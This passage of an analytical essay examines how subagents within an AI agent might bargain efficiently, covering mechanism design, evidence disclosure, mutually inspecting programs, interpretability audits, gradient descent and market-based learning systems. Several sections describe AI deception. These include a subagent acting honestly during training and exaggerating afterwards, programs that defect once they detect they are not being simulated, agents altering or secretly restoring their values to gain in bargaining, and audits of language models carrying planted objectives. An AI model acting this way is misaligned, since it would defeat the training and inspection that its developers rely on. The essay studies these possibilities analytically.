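In the hour example, *G* is 1/6. Suppose first that A and B draw new values every day. An A with a value of 1 gains nothing today but expects the usual gain from tomorrow on, so *G*_A is δ/6. The same holds for a B with a value of 0. The condition becomes 2δ ≥ 1, so δ must again be at least 1/2.

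At the other extreme, A and B draw their values once and keep them for ever. An A with a value of 1 will never want to sell and a B with a value of 0 will never want to buy, so *G*_A and *G*_B are both zero. The series of hours is in effect one large good, and averaging the results of any long-term agreement over time gives a one-day mechanism with the same gains. However patient they are, A and B can therefore do no better than the second best of a one-off bargain, and a pair with values of 0.4 and 0.6 loses 0.2 every day.

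Quotas fail here too. If every hour is worth 0.75 to A and 0.25 to B, each must still mark half of the hours, so an hour is again worth only 0.5 on average to whoever gets it.

For the cases in between, suppose each subagent keeps its value from one day to the next unless a random event gives it a new one. With a δ of 0.9, the results are as follows:

| Daily chance of a new value | *G*_A as a share of *G* | Smallest subsidy per day |
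|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.167 |
| 1/30 | 23% | 0.090 |
| 1/9 | 50% | None needed |
| 1 | 90% | None needed |

If the daily chances of a new value are ρ_A and ρ_B, Skrzypacz and Toikka's condition reduces to

√(ρ_A ρ_B) ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

One subagent's changeable values can therefore make up for the other's stable ones. With a δ of 0.9, if A has a new value every day, B needs one only every 81 days on average.

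Bargaining more often does not make up for impatience. If A and B meet every minute instead of every day, they discount less between meetings, but their values also change less. Suppose each gets a new value every ten days on average and discounts the future at 20% a day. Efficient trade is then impossible without a subsidy, however often they meet. Running an agent's internal negotiations a thousand times faster would not help unless its subagents' values also changed faster.

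A subagent may also have lasting private information even if its values are new each day. In another of Skrzypacz and Toikka's examples, each party privately knows the long-run average of its own values. If this average could lie anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3, no δ below 1 is high enough for full efficiency. If it must lie between 5/12 and 7/12, a δ of 2/3 is enough. So A may have to be patient enough to offset B's uncertainty about A's long-run average as well as its current value.

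Efficient trade is easier when values tend to reverse. If A values tomorrow's hour at only 0.1 whenever it values today's at 0.9, then even when A most wants to keep today's hour, it expects to sell tomorrow's. Appetites that fade once satisfied might behave like this, but a strong and lasting interest would not.

Even when full efficiency is impossible, the loss may shrink over time. Skrzypacz and Toikka study values that drift back towards a long-run average and have no upper or lower limit. Efficient trade then needs a subsidy as large as the entire gain from trade, because a party might start with a value so extreme that it would take almost for ever to return to normal. Under the best unsubsidised rule, the parties trade only if the gap between their values is wide enough, but the required gap shrinks as their initial values become less predictive of their current ones. Subagents that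 made a binding agreement long ago could therefore trade almost efficiently today.

A long negotiation over a single good lacks this advantage. *Bargaining with Mechanisms* (Pęski, 2024) models two parties, each with a fixed value for the good. In each round, one of them is chosen at random and can propose any procedure for deciding who gets it. Even when both parties are almost perfectly patient, the good sometimes goes to the one that values it less.

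### Patience, memory and exit inside an agent

For a subagent, the discount factor δ has to include the chance that it will still exist tomorrow and still deal with the same partner. A craving with a 30% chance of lasting until tomorrow has a δ of at most 0.3, even if it weights tomorrow and today equally. A subroutine that ends with its task has a δ of zero. A person's interest in their career may last for decades, but its values may also be the most stable. The parts of an agent that are patient enough to benefit from repetition may therefore have values that change too little for repetition to help.

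Quotas and accounts both need a record that neither subagent can alter. If A could forget or erase its past claims, it could claim that every hour was important. But memory can also discourage honesty, because B can use an honest report against A for as long as A's value stays the same. So an agent might do better to remember how many strong claims each subagent has made than to let subagents see one another's past reports.

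Leaving usually means returning to the default, such as A keeping all of its hours. The subagent rarely stops existing or moves elsewhere. In Athey and Miller's model, parties keep paying because a party that refuses will never trade again. Ending trade would hurt both parties, so they would be tempted to resume the next day, and Athey and Miller have to assume that they can commit not to. Without this commitment, A could refuse the fee whenever it had nothing to gain from today's trade. The ban need not last forever. With a δ of 0.9, A loses (0.9 + 0.81)/12 from a two-day ban, which is more than the fee of 1/12.

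This kind of threat punishes refusals, which everyone can see. Lies are harder to punish, because B may never find out what the hour was worth to A. If A claims 0.6 when its value is 0.4, the claim will be just as plausible tomorrow. Skrzypacz and Toikka allow a party to make only reports that are possible given its earlier ones, so no report ever proves that an earlier one was false.

The mechanisms instead penalize certain reports, whether or not they are true. When A marks an hour as important, it gives up a mark that it could have used on another hour. This deters lies, but it also means that an honest A with ten important hours out of ten gets the same treatment as a liar. If A's values are independent and equally likely to be high or low, the probability of such a run is only 1 in 1,024. If A cares more than most about how it spends its time, the run is normal, and no one can tell from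 A's claims alone whether it is honest or always exaggerates.

To deter lying, a delayed penalty also has to fall on something the liar cares about. If learning changes A's goals between the lie and the penalty, the later A is penalized for a gain that only the earlier A wanted. If the earlier A expects this, it has little reason to save its marks or protect its reputation, even if the agent as a whole lasts for years.

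## Letting subagents inspect each other's internals

So far, we have assumed that only A knows what the hour is worth to A. This is a natural assumption about people, but one part of a computer program may be able to read another part's code. If B could check A's value, A could no longer profit from exaggerating it.

### Encryption keeps reports secret without making them true

Cryptographic protocols for secure multi-party computation let several parties compute a result together without showing one another their inputs. A and B could use one to run the best unsubsidised rule for the hour, and learn only whether they trade and at what price. According to *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008), such a protocol guarantees that a dishonest party can influence the result no more than it could by talking to a trusted mediator, and learns no more than the mediator would have told it. Parties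 that would have told a mediator the truth therefore have the same reason to run the protocol honestly.

But a party that would have lied to the mediator can enter the same lie into the protocol. As *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* notes, nothing can force a party to use its true input. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem already allows for a perfectly trustworthy mediator, so replacing the mediator with the protocol recovers none of the 0.026 that A and B lose.

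Encryption can still help by keeping their reports separate, as Myerson's high-trade plan requires.

### When silence gives the answer away

The problem changes more deeply if a subagent can prove things about its type. It may stay silent or be vague, but it cannot prove anything false. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) traces the classic analysis of this situation to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. The main result of that analysis is *unravelling*, in which listeners treat silence as bad news, so everyone with better news speaks up, until nobody is hiding anything.

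In an earlier example, only A knew the hour's quality *q*, and the hour was worth *q* to A and *q* + 0.2 to B. Suppose B pays 0.1 more than the quality A proves or, if A proves nothing, 0.1 more than the average quality of the hours A stays silent about. If A always stayed silent, B would pay 0.6, so A would do better to prove any quality above 0.5. The average quality of the unproven hours would then be 0.25, so A would also prove any quality above 0.25, and so on. In the end B knows the quality and always gets the hour.

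Unravelling can also reveal tastes. Suppose A and B can prove their values and then split the difference. B wants to seem less interested than it is, so if B stays silent, A assumes that B values the hour at 1 and asks for a high price. B therefore proves its value if it is 0.6, A does the same if its value is 0.4, and they trade at 0.5. As a result, every good trade happens without a subsidy.

The theorem's proof no longer applies because no type can imitate another. Without evidence, an efficient rule had to leave B an expected gain of at least *b*²/2. With evidence, B gets only *b*²/4 and A gets (1 − *a*)²/4. These average 1/12 each, for a total equal to the available gain of 1/6.

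Some types lose from this. If B's value is 1, it expects a gain of 0.281 under the midpoint rule with sealed bids, but only 0.25 when both sides can prove their values. B would prefer that proof were impossible if its value is above about 0.85, but when proof is possible, declining to give it would reveal that B's value is high.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives an example in which the informed party may do worse on average if it is known to be unable to lie. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker that doesn't know whether the castle is weak will only raid the fields, but one that knows it is weak will destroy it. If everyone knows that the AGI cannot lie, it will say so when the castle is strong. Its silence therefore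 reveals a weak castle, and it loses the castle half the time. An AGI known to lie always suffers the raid, which may be the smaller loss.

Unravelling also requires that proof gains a party something. Ali and colleagues study cases where it doesn't, because the other side would respond by taking the whole gain. Suppose everyone knows that the hour is worth 0 to A, and A names the price. If B proves that its value is 0.6, A will charge 0.6. B can do better by proving only that its value lies between 1/2 and 1, because A's best price is then 0.5. Some possible results are:

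| What B proves | B's expected gain | A's expected gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| Whether its value is in 1/2–1, 1/4–1/2, 1/8–1/4 and so on | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| Its exact value | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

All three are equilibria if A responds to any unexpected proof by assuming the highest value consistent with that proof. Ali and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of such games, voluntary disclosure can come as close as we like to any result B could have achieved by committing in advance to what A would learn. Evidence therefore makes efficient trade possible here, but the subagents may instead end up in an equilibrium where B discloses nothing.

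Other researchers have found further obstacles. Listeners may not know whether a party has any evidence to show, disclosure may be costly, and some listeners may fail to draw the right conclusion from silence.

### A country with a weak point

Evidence may also reveal too much. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries on the verge of war over a territory. Country 1 offers a division, and country 2 accepts it or fights. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong. Country 2 also has a weak point that country 1 could profitably attack if it knew where to strike.

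Suppose the territory is worth 1, war costs each side 0.1, and country 2 would win a war with probability 0.6 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. A weak country 2 accepts a share of 0.2, while a strong one accepts no less than 0.5. If country 1 thinks the chance of a strong army is below 60%, its best offer is 0.2. A strong country 2 then fights, although both countries would prefer a peaceful division.

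Country 2 could invite inspectors to see its army, but they would also find its weak point. Country 1 would then offer 0.5, which is no more than country 2 expects from war, and attack the weak point as well. A strong country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, adds that there would be no war if country 2 had no weak point, or if it could show its strength without revealing the weak point.

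They expect software to face the same difficulty. A neural network may have no clean boundary between the part that determines how much A values the hour and the part that determines how A bargains. If A has to reveal all its parameters to prove how much it values the hour, B may also learn how to exploit A in later bargaining.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1 has already bound itself to offer a share equal to country 2's chance of winning, and not to exploit the weak point. A strong country 2 then gets 0.6 and country 1 gets 0.4, so each does 0.1 better than in a war. The promise would not work without inspection, because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong.

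### Devices that disclose only to each other

DiGiovanni and Clifton generalise this solution to any number of parties. Once each party knows its type, it submits a *device*, which reads the other parties' devices and then decides whom to show its party's type and what its party will do. The parties also share a random signal, so that they can coordinate on lotteries. The agreed device works as follows:

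1. It proves its party's type to every party that runs the agreed device, and to nobody else.
2. If everyone runs the agreed device, it carries out its part of an agreed plan, which may depend on everyone's type.
3. If one party runs something else, it joins the others in punishing that party.

The plan must be *feasible*, meaning that the parties have some way to carry it out, and *interim individually rational*. In this setting, the second condition means that the others have a punishment τ that would leave no type of party *j* better off than under the plan:

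*x*_j(*t*_j) ≥ max E[*u*_j(*t*, *a*_j, τ)], where the maximum is over *j*'s possible actions *a*_j.

Here *x*_j(*t*_j) is what party *j* expects from the plan when its type is *t*_j. The punishment may depend on the types of the parties that carry it out. Party *j* must choose its action without knowing those types, so the others' devices withhold them from it.

If everyone runs the agreed device, everyone knows all the types and can follow the plan. If *j* runs anything else, the others still disclose their types to one another, so they can carry out the punishment. *j* then gains nothing, by the condition above, so the agreed devices are an equilibrium. DiGiovanni and Clifton call this a folk theorem, the usual name for results in which threats of punishment can sustain a wide range of agreements. They also prove the converse, that every equilibrium gives the parties payoffs that meet both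 conditions.

Incentive compatibility is no longer required. A may well prefer what the plan would give another type, but the agreed device proves A's true type, and using any other device triggers the punishment. In an earlier theorem by Forges, parties had similar devices but could not prove their types, so incentive compatibility still limited what they could achieve.

For the hour, A and B can agree to trade at the midpoint of their proven values whenever *b* is higher, and to refuse all trade with anyone who runs a different device. No type expects a loss from this plan, so it is an equilibrium, and the pair with values 0.4 and 0.6 trades. The plan also avoids costly conflict, which *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) describes as conflict in which everyone involved would have preferred some other outcome. A commenter on the pizza contract had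 anticipated this kind of conditional disclosure.

The same devices can end wasteful contests, even without an internal currency. Suppose nobody owns the hour, and A and B compete for it by spending computation that neither gets back. In an equilibrium that DiGiovanni and Clifton take from Kovenock and colleagues, both subagents hide their values, and one with value *v* spends *v*²/2. On average, the hour is worth 2/3 to the winner, and the two together spend 1/3. If both ran conditional devices, the one with the higher value could win with a very small bid, and together they would keep nearly all of the 2/3.

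But the theorem doesn't determine which plan the parties choose. Prices just above *a* and just below *b* satisfy its conditions as well as the midpoint does. If A's device accepts only one of these prices and B's accepts only another, each device treats the other as a deviator and the parties don't trade. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that the parties still need to coordinate on a plan. They also grant that no current institution or AI system has the abilities the theorem assumes, including the ability to commit through devices that others can read and nobody can override.

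### Programs that simulate each other

A device that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is fragile, because it treats a rewritten version that behaves identically as a deviation. Tennenholtz's *program equilibrium* (2004) had the same weakness. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In Tennenholtz's version, the players submit programs that can read each other's code. Each can submit one that cooperates only when the two programs are identical, and then neither gains by changing its own.

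Oesterheld's more robust program from 2019 cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. Without the unconditional step, two such programs would simulate each other forever.

DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt this idea to hidden types. Their program simulates the others to check that they disclose their types and follow the plan. Shared random numbers determine when the programs cooperate unconditionally, so that they all do it at the same level of simulation. The programs have no access to their current level, because a program that could detect it was being simulated could behave well in the simulation and defect in the real game.

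These programs form only an approximate equilibrium, because a defector can exploit the unconditional steps. By DiGiovanni and Clifton's formula, the defector gains at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game. Raising ε from 1% to 10% reduces the average depth of the simulations from about 10,000 levels to about 110, but raises the limit on the defector's gain from about 2% of that payoff to 23%.

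A program that reveals its code may also reveal its type before the other side has disclosed anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the code for a party's strategy from the code for its private information. Alternatively, copies of the parties could inspect each other inside a sealed box that lets out only what their devices agree to disclose and deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out more. Encrypted computation might serve as such a box. It can limit what else B learns while checking A's input, though it cannot make that input true.

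### Facts that come out later

Sometimes the parties can wait for the evidence to appear. *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2019) studies contracts whose terms depend on facts that are private now but that everyone can check when the contract takes effect.

In their example, a chip supplier knows whether its chip will be old or new, and a laptop maker knows the same about its other components. The joint profit is $12 million if the other components are old, $9 million if only the chip is old, and $15 million if everything is new. The two companies can agree that the supplier will get $3.5 million for an old chip and $4.5 million for a new one. The supplier gains nothing by pretending to have a new chip, because the laptop maker will see which chip arrives. The payments also don't depend on the laptop maker's components, which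 suits the supplier because it dislikes risk.

De Clippel and colleagues also model the bargaining. Each side proposes a contract, then either accepts the other's terms or insists on its own, which risks a breakdown. They find equilibria in which the two sides always agree. As that risk shrinks, some of these equilibria approach contracts that are efficient given what each side knows when it bargains.

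Such contracts suit subagents whose private information is about facts. If only A knows whether a phone call is likely to interrupt the hour, B can agree to pay 0.5 if no call comes and nothing if one does. But no later event shows how much B wanted the hour, so a contract that depends on B's tastes still needs some way to inspect B's internals.

### Building a successor together

One reader of Ngo's post on coalitions pointed out that an AI system, A, could prove to another system what code it runs by having itself rebuilt. Both systems would monitor the construction of a replacement that runs the code A described. A would then hand all its resources to the replacement and shut down.

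Two systems could build a common successor in the same way. In a simple model, each party submits a program to a construction service, which builds one machine for each distinct program. Each party can then transfer its resources to a machine. In equilibrium, all parties submit the same program and transfer all their resources to the resulting machine, which cooperates if every party has done so. The original parties then can't break their promises, because they no longer have the resources to do so.

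Ngo replied that it solves the problem of hidden values only if the code contains an explicit utility function. If A is a neural network that nobody can interpret, B can watch every step of its construction and still not know A's values. If they then build a successor together, it can serve only the values that each of them reports.

He also saw a problem with explicit utility functions. A might claim that it gets very angry when it doesn't get cake. Even if this began as a lie, A could change itself to make it true, and the construction would then "prove" that A had always been like this.

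### Changing values to bargain better

Miller and colleagues describe the same temptation. Two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that visibly changes itself so that it can't bear to accept less than 80% will probably get $80. But if both agents do this, neither gets anything. Such a change helps an agent only if others can observe it at least partly, so the technology that would let subagents trust each other's values also gives them a reason to alter those values.

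In the hour example, this could cancel the whole benefit of inspection. Suppose A and B will trade at the midpoint of their proven values, but each can first change its own value freely, and each judges the change by its original value. Choosing a new value is then the same as choosing a bid under the midpoint rule. In one equilibrium, each changes its value to what it would have bid. An inspector would read both new values correctly, but the pair that started at 0.4 and 0.6 would still fail to trade.

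Unlike a false bid, a lasting change that made B care less about hours would also lead it to pass up later hours that its original self would have wanted. But Miller and colleagues note that an agent could hide a virus near its code to restore its old values after the deal. The changed agent would want to find and remove the virus, since it no longer shares those values. Its partners would look for evidence that is hard to fake.

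The reader who had described joint construction answered that the parties could bargain over each other's original values, which they might reconstruct from training records. Ngo doubted this, because an agent of equal intelligence can put as much effort into deceiving the others as they put into detecting it. An agent's early behaviour might reveal more, but its partners would struggle to tell a sincere change of values from better concealment. Subagents may be in a stronger position than separate AI systems if the agent they belong to keeps a record of their training that none of them can edit.

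### Whether the copy is genuine

Inspection is also useless if B inspects the wrong thing. In another discussion of conflict between AI systems, a commenter asked how a system could tell whether the copy it receives of its counterpart is genuine. One of the writers conceded that, as far as they knew, no paper on games between programs that read each other's code had explained how. They thought advanced systems might find a way, but might equally find new ways to deceive one another.

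Another commenter suggested giving the other side direct access to the machine running the system, but that system might be a modified copy of a more powerful one elsewhere. A trusted host could sign a record of which model it runs and how that model has changed. Subagents that share one machine already have a common host, but it can confirm only which code is running, not which values that code implements.

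### What interpretability tools can read

Interpretability researchers examine a neural network's internal activity to work out what it represents, so their methods might eventually let B learn what A wants. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) tested whether auditors could find objectives that researchers had planted in two language models. The three objectives were to promote a fictional dessert brand, argue for Ptolemy's epicycles, and advocate for the Flying Spaghetti Monster.

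The researchers looked for activity that they could not account for using a set of reference models. They found internal features that were 5 to 22 times as active when a model pursued its planted objective as in control conversations. Suppressing these features reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of the test answers to none. But the reference models lacked each objective by design, and the objective showed openly in the model's answers to the right prompts, so a subagent's ordinary wish for an hour might stand out much less.

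These features show that an objective is present, but A and B need to know how strongly each wants this particular hour. Even a rough reading of that strength would help a great deal. Suppose inspection reveals only whether each value is above or below 0.5. If A's is below and B's is above, they can trade at 0.5. If both are in the same half, which happens with probability 0.5, they face the original problem at half the scale. The expected loss therefore falls from 0.026 to 0.0065. If inspection reveals which quarter each value is in, the loss falls to 0.0016.

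Even a rough reading of another subagent's internals has to be reliable, and training can make it less so. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained on the activity of models that constantly represent a secret concept can develop a blind spot for that concept, even though one might expect them to become specialists in it. A subagent that learned to inspect another through long exposure might likewise learn to overlook what it most needed to report.

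## Whether gradient descent does the planning that bargaining cannot

Developers who train a neural network can change a subagent's values without first reading them. They choose a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network did on an example, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss. If A and B are parts of such a network, neither can refuse an adjustment, so training might give them the efficient rule for the hour, which they could not reach by bargaining.

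### One objective for every part

Suppose A reports *a* + *s*(1 − *a*) when the hour is worth *a* to it, so that *s* measures how much it exaggerates. B gets the hour whenever *b* is higher than the report. The pair then misses every trade in which *b* lies between A's value and A's report, and the hour is worth

2/3 − *s*²/6

on average to whoever gets it. If the loss falls as this value rises, each step of gradient descent reduces *s* in proportion to *s*/3, so *s* shrinks towards zero and A becomes honest.

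A becomes honest because of the shared objective, not because of the algorithm. Suppose instead that B pays the value A reports, and the loss counts only A's gain. That gain averages *s*(1 − *s*)/3, so the same algorithm pushes *s* towards 1/2. A then asks for a price halfway between its value and 1, the same price it would choose if it made a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) likens training with a single objective to a command economy. It notes that the weights of a network trained by backpropagation, the usual way of computing how to adjust them, have no objectives of their own. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to these weights, because it assumes parties that pursue their own gain and can walk away.

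A *team* is a better model. *Dynamic Team Theory of Stochastic Differential Decision Systems* (2013) describes a team as several decision makers who have different information but a common payoff, and credits the theory to Marschak and Radner. Members have no reason to mislead one another, so the remaining problem is getting information to whoever needs it.

That problem is mild for the hour. If B decides for the team and knows only its own value, it takes the hour when *b* is above 0.5, and the hour is worth 0.625 on average. If A can also tell B whether *a* is above 0.5, the average rises to 0.656. The best unsubsidised bargain averages only 0.641, even with unlimited messages and an internal currency.

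### Small steps and past data

A team with a shared payoff can still fail to find its best plan. *Centralized Versus Decentralized Team Games of Distributed Stochastic Differential Decision Systems* (2013) distinguishes the best plan from a *person-by-person optimal* one, which no member can improve by changing only its own part.

Suppose two parts must each choose the desk or a walk. The agent gets 2 if both choose the walk, 1 if both choose the desk and 0 if they differ. If they choose the walk with probabilities *p* and *q*, the expected payoff is

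2*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

Raising *p* helps only if *q* is above 1/3. If both probabilities start at 1/5, every step of gradient descent lowers both, and training ends at the desk with a payoff of 1. Gradient descent updates both parts at once, but it computes each part's update as if the other stayed fixed. Two parts that could talk would agree to switch, so negotiation does better than gradient descent here.

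Gradient descent also corrects only the mistakes that increase the loss on the training examples. Suppose A exaggerates in one unusual kind of situation, and each step would remove 10% of the remaining exaggeration if every example were of that kind. Removing 90% would then take 22 steps. If only one example in a thousand is of that kind, it takes about 23,000 steps, and if none is, the exaggeration stays. Access to every parameter does not help, because gradient descent uses only each parameter's effect on the loss, not what the parameter represents. Developers would need tools for inspecting the network's internals to find the exaggeration that training does not remove.

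The trainer doesn't know what the hour will be worth to A and B next Thursday either. It can still set a rule in advance for sharing that information, as A and B could by contract before they learned their values, and it doesn't need anyone's consent. But the parts must be able to carry out the rule. The language models that each saw half a maze solved almost none of the mazes, even though they had the same goal and no reason to lie.

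The loss also determines which subagent's values the trained agent keeps. If it rewards only finished reports, training will give A every hour and may remove B's interest in walks. The resulting agent wastes nothing by its own standards, but the original B would have objected to losing its hours and its interest in walks.

### Whether training produces parts with goals of their own

The team model assumes that the parts adopt the trainer's objective. In *Hierarchical Agency*, a conversation with the language model Claude, the researcher Jan Kulveit suggests that a system trained to be both helpful and harmless might instead come to consist of "smaller AIs" that each track one of these aims. They might then interact, and even prepare data for the system's further training. Kulveit offers no measurements to support this conjecture.

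It is not obvious what would count as evidence. Kulveit treats both a whole and its parts as agents when attributing goals to each level helps predict what happens. One reader proposed a stricter test, under which a group has a goal if some combination of beliefs and preferences makes its actual choice the single best one. Suppose two parts can each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both toss. Each part may have its own goal, such as avoiding a match with an opponent it expects to predict its choice. But the pair has no goal under this test, because directly choosing whichever result it preferred would be at least as good as tossing. The pair would pass the test if both parts always chose heads.

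The most direct evidence so far comes from the 2026 audit of language models with planted objectives. Suppressing a few internal features removed the planted behaviour, so a network can contain separable parts that drive it towards a particular aim. But researchers had planted these objectives deliberately, and the audit did not test whether several aims in one network compete or bargain. It is therefore better evidence for goal-like parts than for subagents with private values.

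If a network did contain subagents, they might defeat the training meant to unite them. If subagent A could tell training from ordinary use, it would have a reason to report honestly during training, so that gradient descent left its goal alone, and to exaggerate afterwards. This is worse than the unusual situation above, because A would determine which cases the trainer never saw. Adding more realistic examples would help only until A learned to recognise them. A would need considerable abilities to do this, and would have to acquire them while training kept adjusting it to lower the loss.

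### Training as the designer

In the dispute over incomplete preferences, Wentworth and Lorell suggested that training might do the looking ahead that John and David's pizza contract requires. If it did, it would complete the pair's preferences in advance, and they would not have to agree on anything.

Thornley replied that this changes the conclusion. Coherence arguments were supposed to show that advanced agents will themselves recognise that they must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. But an agent that looks ahead can avoid those strategies by following the Caprice Rule while keeping its incomplete preferences, and a short-sighted agent never notices what it missed, so it sees no reason to change. The remaining result is that designers can get better outcomes from a short-sighted agent by committing it beforehand. Designers may also prefer to leave an agent's preferences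 incomplete. Thornley hopes to do this to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown, though he grants that gradient descent may make it difficult.

He adds that completing the preferences does not always reduce waste. Suppose a short-sighted pair must choose between mushroom and anchovy. In one situation, if the pair takes the anchovy, it can later swap it for an improved mushroom pizza. In the other, if the pair takes the mushroom, it can later swap it for an improved anchovy pizza. If the two situations are equally likely, the pair follows a dominated strategy half the time, whichever topping the designer commits it to. If the chances are 60% and 40%, the right commitment reduces this to 40%. To reduce it further, the designer has to make the pair look ahead, which lets the pair use the Caprice Rule.

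Another commenter defended the appeal to selection, arguing that an agent that pays to go round in circles may have no reason of its own to stop, since every trade satisfies its current preference. On this view, we expect capable agents to avoid such losses because something far-sighted has penalised them. The commenter thought it odd to imagine a process that trained away dominated strategies but left the agent short-sighted. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a formal reply to Wentworth and Lorell, denies that incomplete preferences lead agents to play strictly dominated strategies.

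Thornley seems right about what the argument proves. But for predicting how trained systems behave, it matters less whether the pressure comes from the agent or the trainer. Gradient descent will tend to fill the gaps in preferences that raise the loss during training and leave the others. It also avoids the problem of hidden values, because it doesn't depend on John and David revealing what they want. It gives them preferences that reduce the loss, and these may differ from the terms of any contract the two would have signed.

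### Learning systems built as markets

Some researchers have instead given the parts of a learning system separate incomes. In John Holland's *bucket brigade*, from the 1980s, simple rules bid for the right to act whenever their conditions match the situation. The winners pay their bids to the rules that acted just before them, so a rule that only sets up a later reward can still earn a share of it. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2001) points out that Holland's system does not enforce conservation of money, which may cause inflation.

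Eric Baum's Hayek machine, from the 1990s, added strict property rights and removed agents that went broke. Its agents can invest in their descendants and later profit from them, according to *Stochastic Market Games* (2022). Baum observed that an agent's ideal bid is the total reward the system can expect if that agent acts now and the system acts optimally afterwards.

Chang and colleagues looked for rules that would make such bids an equilibrium, and used Vickrey's. The highest bidder acts and pays the second-highest bid. It then receives any reward its action earns, plus the highest bid in the next auction. Leaving aside the discount on later payments, its gain is

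reward + next highest bid − current second-highest bid.

It has been proved that if every part makes Baum's ideal bid, no part can gain by changing its own bid, and the system as a whole acts optimally.

As with Vickrey's rules for the hour, the problem with these rules is that the seller receives more than the buyer pays. They also allow equilibria in which bids are far from what acting is worth. For example, if acting is worth 1 to one part and 2 to another, bids of 100 and 0 are an equilibrium. The less useful part acts and pays nothing, while the part before it collects 100. Chang and colleagues therefore include at least two copies of every part. Acting is worth the same to each copy, so in the equilibrium with ideal bids the two highest bids are equal and the payments balance.

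Copying B would also make bargaining over the hour efficient. If B and its copy bid against each other, A can sell at a price of *b*. A has no reason to exaggerate its value, because demanding more never raises the price and sometimes loses the sale. Every good trade happens without a subsidy. But B's expected gain falls from 0.07 under the midpoint rule to zero, so it would not agree to this, and the copies could collude to keep the price down. A developer can copy software without its agreement, which makes the remedy more practical inside an agent than between two firms.

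In Chang and colleagues' experiments, each part chose its bids with a small neural network trained to increase that part's own gain. In one test, the system had to move five steps along a line to reach a reward of 0.8. Without copies of the parts, it failed to learn the best policy. Under two payment rules the bids fell almost to zero, and under a third the part that moved away from the reward outbid the part that moved towards it. The system learned fastest when it had copies and the seller received the second-highest bid. A similar system learned to rotate and shift distorted images of digits so that a fixed classifier recognised about 93% of them.

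These parts have less to bargain over than A and B. The part that has just acted must sell the right to act next, so it cannot hold out for a higher price. All the money ultimately comes from one reward, and although the parts disagree about who should earn it, they don't differ in how much they value reports and walks.

Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, object that a subagent with an exact copy earns nothing and so has no reason to participate. They used language-model agents that differed in cost or skill, and trained a small network to bid for each one. In a simulated chain of translators with one agent per link, the only bidder at a link had no reason to offer much, so agents earlier in the chain could not cover their costs and went bankrupt. The bankruptcies left other agents without competition, until the whole market failed.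 With two slightly different agents per link, two of the four bidding methods kept the chain going. With four agents per link, all four methods did.

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, rebuilt Baum's machine with language-model agents that differ only in their prompts. Each newcomer bids slightly more than its rivals, so it gets at least one chance to act, and its bid then stays fixed. Successful agents produce variants of themselves, and bankrupt ones make way for amended versions. The table compares average success rates in both projects with those of a single agent that used the same underlying model:

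| Project and task | Market | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemp and colleagues, research questions | 73.4% | 48.4% |
| Gemp and colleagues, olympiad mathematics | 74.8% | 69.2% |
| Gemp and colleagues, questions that combine two documents | 85.0% | 84.8% |
| Qi and colleagues, mathematics | 43.9% | 51.9% |
| Qi and colleagues, financial research | 52.5% | 45.0% |

Qi and colleagues emphasise their best mathematics run, which reached 57.0%, but the average run did worse than the single agent. The market's agents were at a disadvantage there because each could write only short outputs. In financial research, removing the auction lowered the average from 52.5% to 48.0%, while not replacing failed agents lowered it to 26.0%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from selecting better agents, not from the prices they pay one another.

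Gemp and colleagues' results also depend partly on central planning, because in all three tasks a separate model assessed the situation before the agents bid. In the olympiad problems, a single controller that decided when to refine an answer reached 72.6%, so the auction may account for only about two percentage points. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) add that market coordination works when agents can price their own costs and constraints accurately. Gemp and colleagues train separate bidding networks because they consider untrained language models poor at this.

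Markets and gradient descent are more alike than the contrast between bargaining and planning suggests. If a part turns an input *x* into an output *f*(*x*) that sells for *p* per unit, a small increase in input is worth *p* · *f*′(*x*) per unit. Backpropagation multiplies derivatives along a network in the same way. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, use this similarity to show how prices could pass backwards through a market, and also show that a market can perform the same calculation as any simple, standard neural network. Balduzzi (2014), in *Cortical prediction markets*, argues that simplified neurons already behave like agents under scoring rules that reward honest estimates.

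Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that a market that tries out many simple agents and keeps the profitable ones is less efficient than gradient descent, because nothing guides its search towards better agents. The market also has to store many agents it may never use. They suggest letting each agent learn by backpropagation as well. Gemp and colleagues do something similar with their bidding networks. In auctions where winners pay their own bids, this training teaches the agents to bid less than they estimate the work is worth.
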